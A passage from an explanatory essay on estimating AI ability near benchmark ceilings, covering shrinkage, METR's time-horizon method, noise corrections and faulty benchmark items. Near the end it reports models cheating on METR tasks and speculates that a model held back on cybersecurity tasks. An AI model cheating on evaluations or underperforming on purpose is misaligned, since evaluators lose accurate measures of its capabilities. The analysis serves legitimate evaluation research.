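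and θ̂ is the estimate from its own results alone. With τ = 1, a model near θ = 0 on the 40-item test keeps about 91 percent of its distance from the average, and a model near θ = 4 keeps only about 41 percent. The formula is rough at the top, where standard errors are unreliable, but the direction is clear. The models that the test measures worst get pulled the most.

A new model's perfect score is some evidence that the population is more spread out than the evaluator thought. If μ is 0, about one model in 950 would get a perfect score when τ = 1, and about one in 31 when τ = 2, so the score favours the wider spread by about 31 to 1. But if the data also include 30 older models whose abilities are known precisely and have a standard deviation of 1, those abilities favour τ = 1 over τ = 2 by about 14,000 to 1. The analysis will therefore treat the new model as an ordinary member of a narrow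 population and shrink its estimate accordingly.

Hierarchical models can still be useful, because evaluation data often have layers, such as repeated runs of the same task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, built by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, for quantifying uncertainty in such data when testing advanced systems is expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical Bayesian models gave less biased estimates on question-and-answer benchmarks than methods that ignored the layers, and the most stable results on a benchmark of longer tasks. Those are good reasons to share information between runs and tasks. Whether to share it between AI models is a separate decision, and it is this sharing that lowers a new model's estimate.

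Fithian's reanalysis of METR's tasks models task difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data, with tasks from the same family tied more closely together. Each AI's ability is a free parameter, so its estimate isn't pulled toward those of the other AIs, but an AI that passed every run would have an infinite estimate.

Another option is to keep the hierarchical prior but let its mean rise with a model's release date. A new model is then compared with the trend's prediction for that date. The estimate now depends on the shape of the trend, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable shapes fit METR's data about equally well. The four gave similar estimates for past models but very different forecasts for future ones, so the choice of shape would matter for a model stronger than any yet tested.

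METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) presents no results from Bayesian models because the author had not yet explored them thoroughly enough. The author thought more complex statistical models were unlikely to move estimates outside the existing confidence intervals. Estimates for the strongest AI models could still change a lot within those intervals, since the one for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

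### Bias in logits and bias in hours

Whether an estimator is too high or too low on average also depends on the unit. Suppose a model's true time horizon is 16 hours, and the evaluator's estimate is equally likely to be 8 hours or 32. The estimate is one doubling too low half the time and one doubling too high the other half, so it is right on average when measured in doublings. In hours, the average estimate is 20, which is 25 percent too high.

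More generally, if the errors in the natural logarithm of the horizon are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average estimate in hours is too high by a factor of

e^(s²/2)

If the standard deviation is one doubling, s is 0.69 and the estimate is 27 percent too high. With two doublings, the estimate is 2.6 times what it should be. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds very roughly to a standard deviation of just under one doubling, which would inflate the average by about 23 percent.

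Conversely, an estimator with a standard deviation of one doubling that is too low by about a third of a doubling on average in log hours would be right on average in hours. Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether time horizons near the ceiling are overestimated.

METR's method works in log hours. As Fithian sets it out, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of the task's length t in human time:

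ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero, which is 2^(α/β). If the relationship between difficulty and log time is curved, as Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, an estimate that is right on average in logits may not be right on average in log hours.

Posterior means and modes also change with the unit. After 40 passes in 40, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior with a mode of 4.39 and a mean of 5.65 in logits. For the pass rate, the posterior mean is 98.8 percent, which converts to 4.39 logits, and the mode is 100 percent, which converts to infinity. If each logit were worth one doubling of the time horizon, the posterior mean in hours would be infinite, because the upper tail of the posterior shrinks more slowly than the hours grow.

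The posterior median, 5.17 logits, is the same ability in every unit, because converting units doesn't change the order of abilities. For the same reason, the probability of being above the threshold stays at 77 percent whether the evaluator expresses the threshold in logits, as a pass rate or in hours, although a different prior would change it.

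## The view that estimates near the ceiling are too high

The most detailed argument that time horizons near the ceiling are too high comes from METR and concerns its own measurements. In March 2026 METR recalculated its horizons under a range of assumptions that seemed as reasonable as its usual ones. Most of these lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent AI models. The changes were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest on METR's chart.

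### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 percent time horizon. The version that METR tested in March uses 228 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Each AI attempts each task several times, typically eight. With natural logarithms and the 50 percent horizon written as h, METR's formula for the chance P of passing a task that takes people a time t becomes

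P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each AI, choosing the values that maximise

Σ w(S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P))

where S is the share of attempts at a task that the AI passed and w is the task's weight. The weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 tasks counts for as much as four unrelated ones.

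With h and β in hand, METR can calculate the horizon for any success rate q:

h(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

The 80 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon, h, divided by 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, so its β was about 0.6. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) warned that the two horizons are not independent estimates. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so an AI that gets better at very long tasks can get a shorter 80 percent horizon.

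METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve to the resulting sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the fitted horizons form the interval. Drawing families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found in their reanalysis that 83 percent of the sets of attempts in METR's data were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent.

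### Why a shallow slope lengthens the horizon of a strong AI

Several of the problems METR identified make the fitted slope too shallow. Suppose an AI passes 70 percent of the tasks that take people 3 hours, and the data determine this point on its curve well. If the slope β is 1, the 50 percent horizon is 7 hours. If β is 0.6, it is 12.3 hours, because success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon instead falls from 1 hour 45 minutes to about 1 hour 13 minutes.

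For a weak AI, the same error shortens the 50 percent horizon. An AI that passes only 30 percent of the 3-hour tasks would have a horizon of 77 minutes with a β of 1 and 44 minutes with a β of 0.6. The direction of the effect depends on whether the well-measured part of the curve covers tasks shorter or longer than the 50 percent horizon, and for an AI near the ceiling nearly all of it covers shorter tasks.

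Failures on very long tasks would normally correct a slope that was too shallow, but the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 would pass 37 percent of 30-hour tasks and that its success rate wouldn't fall to 20 percent until tasks were about 120 hours long. An AI with a 1-hour horizon and the same slope would reach 20 percent at about 10 hours, where METR has tasks to check the prediction. The lack of longer tasks is the main reason that modelling choices with little effect on older AIs can change the estimate for the newest one by hours.

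### The penalty on the slope

One cause of shallow slopes was a mistake. Until March 3, 2026, METR's code didn't find the maximum-likelihood values of h and β. It maximised

C Σ w(S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call a term like −β² regularisation. It makes large slopes costly, so every fitted curve came out somewhat shallower than the data supported. The effect is a form of shrinkage, but because it pulled the slope toward zero rather than the ability toward an average, it made strong AIs look more capable.

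METR corrected the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which effectively removes the penalty. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent AIs by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier AIs less. The 80 percent horizons had been too low for every AI. The estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction, so the reductions described below start from that number.

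### Failures on very short tasks

A steep curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take people a minute or less, but AIs occasionally fail such tasks. These failures have a large effect on a maximum likelihood fit. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9 percent success, compared with 3.9 if it predicted 98 percent. Making the whole curve shallower can reduce this penalty, but for a strong AI it also moves the 50 percent point to longer tasks.

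METR tested the size of this effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made Claude Opus 4.6's record strictly better, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The other AIs' 50 percent horizons changed little.

A measure that gives an AI a longer horizon for failing at easy work is hard to defend. But erasing all the short failures is an extreme correction, since some of them may reflect real limits. METR also tried a milder correction, multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995 so that the curve always allows at least a 1 in 200 chance of a lapse. It based that figure loosely on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. This gave a horizon of about 11.2 hours, so a lapse rate that low accounts for only a small part of the drop to 9 hours.

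### Other curves

The logistic function is only one of many that fall from 1 to 0. METR tried about ten alternatives, including:

- a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. Ten units above the midpoint it still predicts failure 3 percent of the time, where the logistic predicts about 1 failure in 22,000;
- a Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis, which treats an AI's failure on a longer task like a death at a later age;
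- fits that minimise squared error instead of maximising likelihood, so that a confident mistake costs much less;
- smoothing methods that assume no particular formula, such as averaging the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

For recent AIs, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

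The most persuasive alternative keeps the logistic formula but gives all AIs the same slope. METR's results imply that this raises Claude Opus 4.6's slope from 0.6 to about 0.84 and puts its 50 percent horizon at about 8.4 hours. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks and predicting the AI's results on the missing family. The common slope had the lowest error on both measures METR used. It also beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures in Nguyen and Fithian's later comparison.

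This is better evidence than a list of plausible alternatives because it favours one of them, and that one gives a shorter horizon. It is still indirect evidence about the top of the scale. The prediction errors are averages over many AIs, most of them far from the ceiling, and no task in the suite could test whether Claude Opus 4.6 fails at 60-hour work as often as the steeper curve predicts. If the newest AIs lose reliability more gradually than older ones did as tasks get longer, a common slope would make their estimated horizons too short.

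### Dropping the public tasks

About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so an AI could have seen them in training. They include 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST (the source of most of the longer tasks), one of the 66 very short tasks, and all five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR dropped the public tasks, most AIs' 50 percent horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

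The fall came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0 and 50 percent of its attempts at four RE-Bench tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 100 percent on three of them and 86 percent on the fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks turned up no sign that the AI had memorised the RE-Bench ones. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at that kind of work in general.

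METR interprets the scores as legitimate and the gap as a sign that a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially. If so, the private-only figure is weak evidence of upward bias, because removing long tasks that an AI passed will shorten its horizon, just as removing long tasks that it failed will lengthen it. The comparison does show that the headline figure of 12 hours depended on a few results of one type.

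### Errors in the human times

The formula treats t as exactly known, but the human times are uncertain. For a task that people have completed, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed it, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate. METR acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time.

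METR measured the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and early estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80 percent of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of 4. In one example from *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the dataset lists the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

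Noise of this kind doesn't cancel out at the top of the range. Suppose a suite has five tasks that really take 8 hours for every one that takes 30. With errors as large as those in METR's estimates, about 10 percent of the 8-hour tasks and half of the 30-hour tasks would be listed at 30 hours or more. So about half of the tasks listed at 30 hours or more would really take 8. An AI that passed those 8-hour tasks would get credit for much longer work than it had done.

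Noise in the task lengths also flattens the fitted curve, because it mixes easier and harder tasks at every listed length. For a strong AI, a flatter curve raises the estimated 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent horizon.

The listed times may also be too long on average. METR says on its methods page that they are likely longer than an expert would need, because the people it hires have less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. But this would lengthen the estimated horizons of weak and strong AIs alike, so it isn't specific to the ceiling.

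#### Capping the lengths

The simplest test in the METR analysis capped every listed time at 8 hours. METR chose that cap because it had good reason to think that several tasks take at least that long. The cap lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent AIs by 10 to 15 percent and changed those of older AIs less.

Shortening tasks should shorten horizons even if the original lengths were right, so part of this drop isn't evidence of error. On the other hand, the cap doesn't correct many possible errors, such as a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours. METR was somewhat reassured that a few horizons stayed above 8 hours, since this suggests that wildly overestimated tasks aren't responsible for the long horizons. But with a cap of 8 hours, any horizon above 8 is an extrapolation past the end of the suite. It shows that the AI probably passes more than half of the longest tasks, but how far it exceeds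 8 hours depends on the slope.

#### Adding noise in order to subtract it

The second test uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the listed times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR proceeded as follows:

1. It modelled the existing noise as a random multiplier on each task's length. The natural logarithm of the multiplier has a standard deviation of 1.05 for an estimated length and 0.78/√n for a length based on n successful human attempts. It treated the very short tasks as free of noise.
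2. It added further noise with λ times the variance of the existing noise, making 200 altered datasets for each value of λ, and calculated the time horizon in each.
3. It fitted the curve e^(kλ) to the ratio of the altered horizons to the original one, where k measures how strongly noise inflates the horizon.
4. It set λ to −1. The total noise variance is 1 + λ times the original, so this corresponds to no noise at all, and the corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−k).

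For Claude Opus 4.6, k was about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance lengthened the horizon by about 57 percent on average, and removing the noise should shorten it by about 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR repeated the calculation with other curves and with only the private tasks. The uncorrected figures for the last three curves below are calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

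| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, with a 1-in-200 lapse rate | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, common slope | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The common slope hardly changes when METR corrects for noise, while the other curves drop to roughly the same level. This suggests that the common slope and the noise correction largely fix the same problem, so it would be a mistake to multiply their reductions as if they were independent. Taking off 35 percent for the curve and then 36 percent for the noise would give about 5 hours on the full set of tasks, well below any of the corrected figures for that set.

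METR put the likely reduction for Claude Opus 4.6 at 25 to 40 percent under its current formula but warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. SIMEX always extrapolates to negative values of λ, where nothing can be observed. The results also varied widely between simulated datasets. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the 95 percent range ran from no change in the horizon to an increase of 150 percent. For one of the smoothing methods, the calculation failed because some of the fitted curves never crossed 50 percent. METR could not rule out a true effect anywhere from 0 to 60 percent, and it was less sure about this issue than about any other it examined.

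The correction did not substantially change the 50 percent horizons of AIs before Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, METR reported in its January note that adding random noise to the human times had little effect on the original results. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so errors of a factor of 3 or 4 barely affect the long-run trend. Such errors matter much more for a single AI whose horizon lies among the longest tasks.

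### Picking the highest estimate

Even if every estimate were right on average, the highest of several would tend to be too high. The top-ranked AI usually ranks first partly because it is capable and partly because errors in its estimate happened to raise it.

If five AIs have the same true horizon and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest estimate will typically be about 50 percent too high. That standard deviation matches the historical size METR gives for its error bars, a factor of about 2 in each direction. If the standard deviation is a full doubling, which is roughly what the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies, the highest estimate will typically be 2.2 times the true value.

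Near the ceiling, METR can also measure some AIs more precisely than others. If the five are equally capable but one has errors twice as wide as the others', that one will rank first about 31 percent of the time instead of 20. The AI with the least reliable estimate is then the most likely to make the headline. Shrinking the estimates toward a common average would counteract this, but METR fits each AI separately.

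The effect is smaller in practice for two reasons. All the AIs attempt the same tasks, so they share part of their error, and that part doesn't affect which one scores highest. If half the error variance were shared, the 50 percent overestimate in the first example would fall to about 33 percent. Newer AIs also tend to be better than older ones, and when one AI is far ahead of the rest, luck explains little of its lead.

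The selection happens mainly in which estimates people pay attention to. METR says it publishes every estimate it can stand behind once the AI is public, whether or not the estimate sets a record. But The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to outdo each other's scores, and investors studying the chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Claude Opus 4.6 drew this attention because its estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee quoted METR's David Rein, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

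### How much the corrections change

However, METR found that most of the variants stayed within its published confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lower bound of that interval is 5.3 hours. Only the most heavily corrected estimates, which use private tasks alone and also remove the noise, come close to that bound, and two fall just below it.

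However, finding the lower figures inside such a wide interval does little to defend the point estimate. The interval shows how much the result would vary with a different draw of tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or for a bias that affects every draw in the same direction. A reader who took 12 hours as the best single guess would have reason to move toward 7 or 8, even though both figures lie well inside the interval.

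The argument also applies only to the 50 percent horizon. Most of these corrections leave the 80 percent horizon unchanged or make it longer, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it drops. METR thinks noise in the task lengths alone may have made 80 percent horizons about 20 percent too short, although it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 50 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older AIs. If the danger comes from what an AI can do reliably, correcting the slope makes recent AIs look more capable.

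METR bases its human times only on successful attempts, which lowers both horizons. A task can have a short listed time because one person finished it quickly, even if several others failed after many hours. METR left the failures out because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but it accepts that counting them would make the measured task lengths longer. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted them in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent, an increase similar in size to many of the reductions that METR found.

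## The view that estimates near the ceiling are too low

People who think estimates near the ceiling are too low argue that a single published figure doesn't show how much higher the model's ability might be, and that the few failures that keep the figure finite may have little to do with ability. They also argue that underestimating a model that may be dangerous is worse than overestimating it.

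### The missing upper end

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those 31. Critics of METR's chart pointed out in April 2026 that the shorter tasks add little information about a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 98 percent success rate on the 82 tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, and a model with a horizon of either 5 or 50 hours would be expected to score about the same.

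The critics also objected that the chart cut off the top of the model's confidence interval, so readers couldn't see how much longer the horizon might be. The 12-hour estimate is 2.3 times the lower end of that interval, but the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate.

The interval is lopsided because of how METR resamples its tasks. When a resampled suite leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to bring the fitted curve down, so the horizon can become very long. When the suite contains extra copies of those failures, the many passes on shorter tasks keep the horizon from falling as far. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

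Adding more long tasks reduces uncertainty about how high the true value could be. On METR's older suite, which had 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On the newer suite, which had 31 such tasks, the upper end was 2.3 times the estimate, and the estimate was 11 percent higher than on the older suite.

A lopsided interval doesn't prove that the estimate is too low. If resampled estimates often land far above the original one, the original may also have landed far above the truth. The basic bootstrap, a standard method, reverses the interval for this reason. Applied to the logarithm of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, it would give roughly 2.2 to 27 hours. The likelihood, which involves no resampling, is better evidence that the true value could be far above the estimate. With 39 passes on the 40-item test, its 95 percent limits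 are 1.6 logits below the maximum-likelihood estimate and 3.0 logits above it. A strong model might therefore be much more capable than its estimate suggests, but these limits don't show that it probably is.

### One failure in forty

Those 39 passes give an estimate of ln 39, or about 3.66, if a sufficiently able model would never fail. Suppose instead that a fraction ε of attempts fail whatever the model's ability, for instance because the answer key is wrong or the test software crashes. The chance of passing an item becomes

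P = (1 − ε)σ(θ)

Setting P to 39/40 and solving for θ gives

θ = ln(0.975/(0.025 − ε))

The estimate is 4.17 if ε is 1 percent, 5.27 if it is 2 percent, and infinite if it is 3 percent. At 3 percent, even a perfect model would fail more than one item in 40 on average, so every increase in ability makes the observed result more probable.

The test results can't show which value of ε is right. A model with an ability of 3.66 and no unavoidable failures has a 37.3 percent chance of failing exactly one item in 40, while an infinitely able model with ε at 3 percent has a 36.6 percent chance.

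Unavoidable failures mainly affect the upper limit on ability. The upper limit of 6.66 disappears once ε exceeds about 1 in 780, whereas the lower limit rises only from 2.06 to 2.25 even with ε at 2 percent.

When METR allowed for lapses, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon became shorter, not longer, because METR also refitted the slope of the curve, which is fixed in the 40-item example. But that effect came from failures on short tasks, and excusing failures on the longest tasks lengthens the horizon. The case for underestimation therefore depends on whether failures on the hardest tasks reflect a lack of ability.

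### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers use the models' answers to decide which items to check first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assume that a single ability explains the scores. If so, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass the others, and an item that breaks this pattern is suspect. They applied the method to nine benchmarks, and human reviewers found evident flaws in up to 84 percent of the flagged items.

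Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used an item response formula with a floor c and a ceiling d for each item:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the official answer, so 1 − d plays the same role as ε but can differ between items. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They set aside 1,822 items, mostly because all the generative models gave the same answer.

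They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 remaining items once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the chance of matching the official answer falls as ability rises. If that version fitted better, they flagged the item as probably mislabelled.

They flagged 874 items, about 5 percent. As a check, GPT-5.4 assessed each official answer using the judgments of several strong models. It found the official answer wrong in 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious cases, excluding items without a single defensible answer. Of all 874 flagged items, 81 percent had a wrong official answer or no single defensible answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items.

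The flagged share was below 1 percent in multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and 4 percent in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 32 percent in one part of RM-Bench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers.

The method cannot distinguish a faulty answer key from a question on which weak models guess at random and strong ones converge on the same tempting wrong answer. This limitation matters most near the ceiling. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for review. Deleting them automatically might remove the items that reveal a weakness shared by the strongest models. GPT-5.4 may share that weakness, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent expert's.

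### How many of the remaining failures errors can explain

On some well-known benchmarks, errors are common enough to account for most of the failures of the best models:

| Benchmark | Highest score reported | Items found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 93% | about 6.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | 4% flagged, not confirmed |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3% | about 30% |

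The MMLU figures are from Lee, who concludes that a score much above 93 percent is impossible without cheating. The top GPQA Diamond score is from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page updated in September 2026. That score implies 4.5 percent of failures, close to Land and Bikel's 4 percent of flagged items. The failures may be mostly on those items, but they could be on others.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82 of the 500 in the benchmark. The most common fault was that the tests required a detail the problem description never mentioned, such as a function name.

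Those 82 problems could explain most of the 19 percent that the best model still failed, but only if models can't pass them. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes, a sign that it had seen the material in training. If all 31 were among the 82, the other 51 faulty problems would make up only about 10 percent of the benchmark.

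Faulty items can also raise scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The best models pass 80.3 percent of all tasks, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. One known cause is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, is a clearer case of errors making models look weaker. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that 20 percent of the problems were probably out of reach, after allowing for errors in 10 percent. Epoch AI considered that allowance conservative because it then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent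 of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose, while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

Correcting a benchmark can change how models rank. About 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K are invalid, and Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after the benchmark was revised. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out that near the ceiling, one or two poor items can decide the order of the best models.

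Evaluators who look for errors only among a model's failures will push its estimate up. METR read failed runs by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Dropping seven of them raised the model's 50 percent horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure" because it would have kept any task the model passed for a bad reason. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28 percent, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

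### Limits, refusals and cheating

A model can also fail a sound task because it runs out of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI allows a million tokens per problem, and a model that exceeds the limit without answering scores zero. A model that fails this way might have solved the problem with a higher limit. But a higher limit doesn't always help much. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

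Refusals are harder to assess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every METR task in the 2-to-4-hour range, which pulled down its whole fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the range had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that Anthropic's caution about dangerous cyber skills caused the failures. This explanation is a guess. The score understated what the model could do if it refused the tasks or held back, but not if Anthropic had simply trained it less on cybersecurity.

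Cheating can change the result far more. In June 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Counting every such attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so the lower figure may be too low. The higher figure is no better a measure of ability, because it gives full credit for work the model didn't do and lies far outside the range that METR considers reliable.

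### Which number a safety decision needs

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it aimed for an upper limit on ability, because ruling out a danger requires one. It looked for ways it might be badly underestimating the model, and used the 97.5th percentile of its projections to get a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AIs to speed up AI research tenfold or sustain themselves outside human control, the two dangers it was considering.

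The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is below the 20 hours that METR had judged safe, but the top of its interval, 66 hours, is more than three times that level. An evaluator who reported only the 12 hours, or a figure that shrinkage had lowered further, would be making the error that usually does more harm, since releasing a dangerous model is worse than adding needless safeguards. This supports reporting a cautious upper figure, but it isn't evidence that the central estimate is too low.

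### Excuses and reliability

The main danger of allowing for unavoidable failures is excusing real ones. If a model passes 39 of 40 attempts, an evaluator who assumes that 3 percent of attempts fail regardless of ability has made the single failure irrelevant. The allowance therefore needs evidence other than the score, such as a review of the items by people who don't know which ones the model failed.

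Even a well-supported allowance may cover too much, because the formula does not distinguish wrong answer keys from careless slips by the model. Only wrong answer keys are a reason to think that the model would do better outside the test, since it will make careless slips in use too.

Another objection is that the 50 percent horizon doesn't measure reliable performance. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and some commentators concluded that the model had broken the scale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50 percent success rate, which is a low bar, and that METR's existing tasks still left plenty of headroom at 80 percent and more at 95.

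Marcus is right about the headroom. Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes, and METR has many tasks both shorter and longer than that, so the ceiling is much less of a problem at 80 percent. Much higher success rates are hard to test, however. METR explains that a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. If 2 percent of attempts fail regardless of the model's ability, no model can reach 99 percent at any task length.

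Low reliability is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. If a single mistake would expose or ruin the model's plan, the 80 or 95 percent horizon is more relevant. Someone who can check the model's work and try again needs only one success. But a 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and retrying helps more on some than on others. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mainly have helped with that last third.

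## The view that the lost information can be recovered

Some researchers think evaluators can use other evidence to recover much of the information that a near-perfect benchmark score leaves out. This evidence is usually available, and includes the model's results on other benchmarks and a record of how it solved each task.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. It treated each benchmark much as item response theory treats an item:

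score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α corresponds to an item's discrimination. The slope is low for a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty.

Models tested on several benchmarks can be used to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and two older models score 88 and 95 percent on it, so their capabilities are about 2 and 3. On a harder benchmark they score 12 and 27 percent, which is −2 and −1 in logits. One extra unit of capability added one logit, so the harder benchmark also has a slope of 1, and its difficulty must be 4. A new model then scores 100 percent on the easy benchmark and 73 percent on the harder one. Its score on the harder benchmark gives a capability of 5, which could not be estimated from its score on the easy one.

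Small errors can grow along such a chain. If the second older model had scored 97 percent on the easy benchmark instead of 95, the same steps would give the harder benchmark a slope of 0.68 and the new model a capability of 6.4. In practice, many models link each pair of benchmarks, and some of these errors cancel out. Epoch AI had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

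Like other item response scales, this one has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

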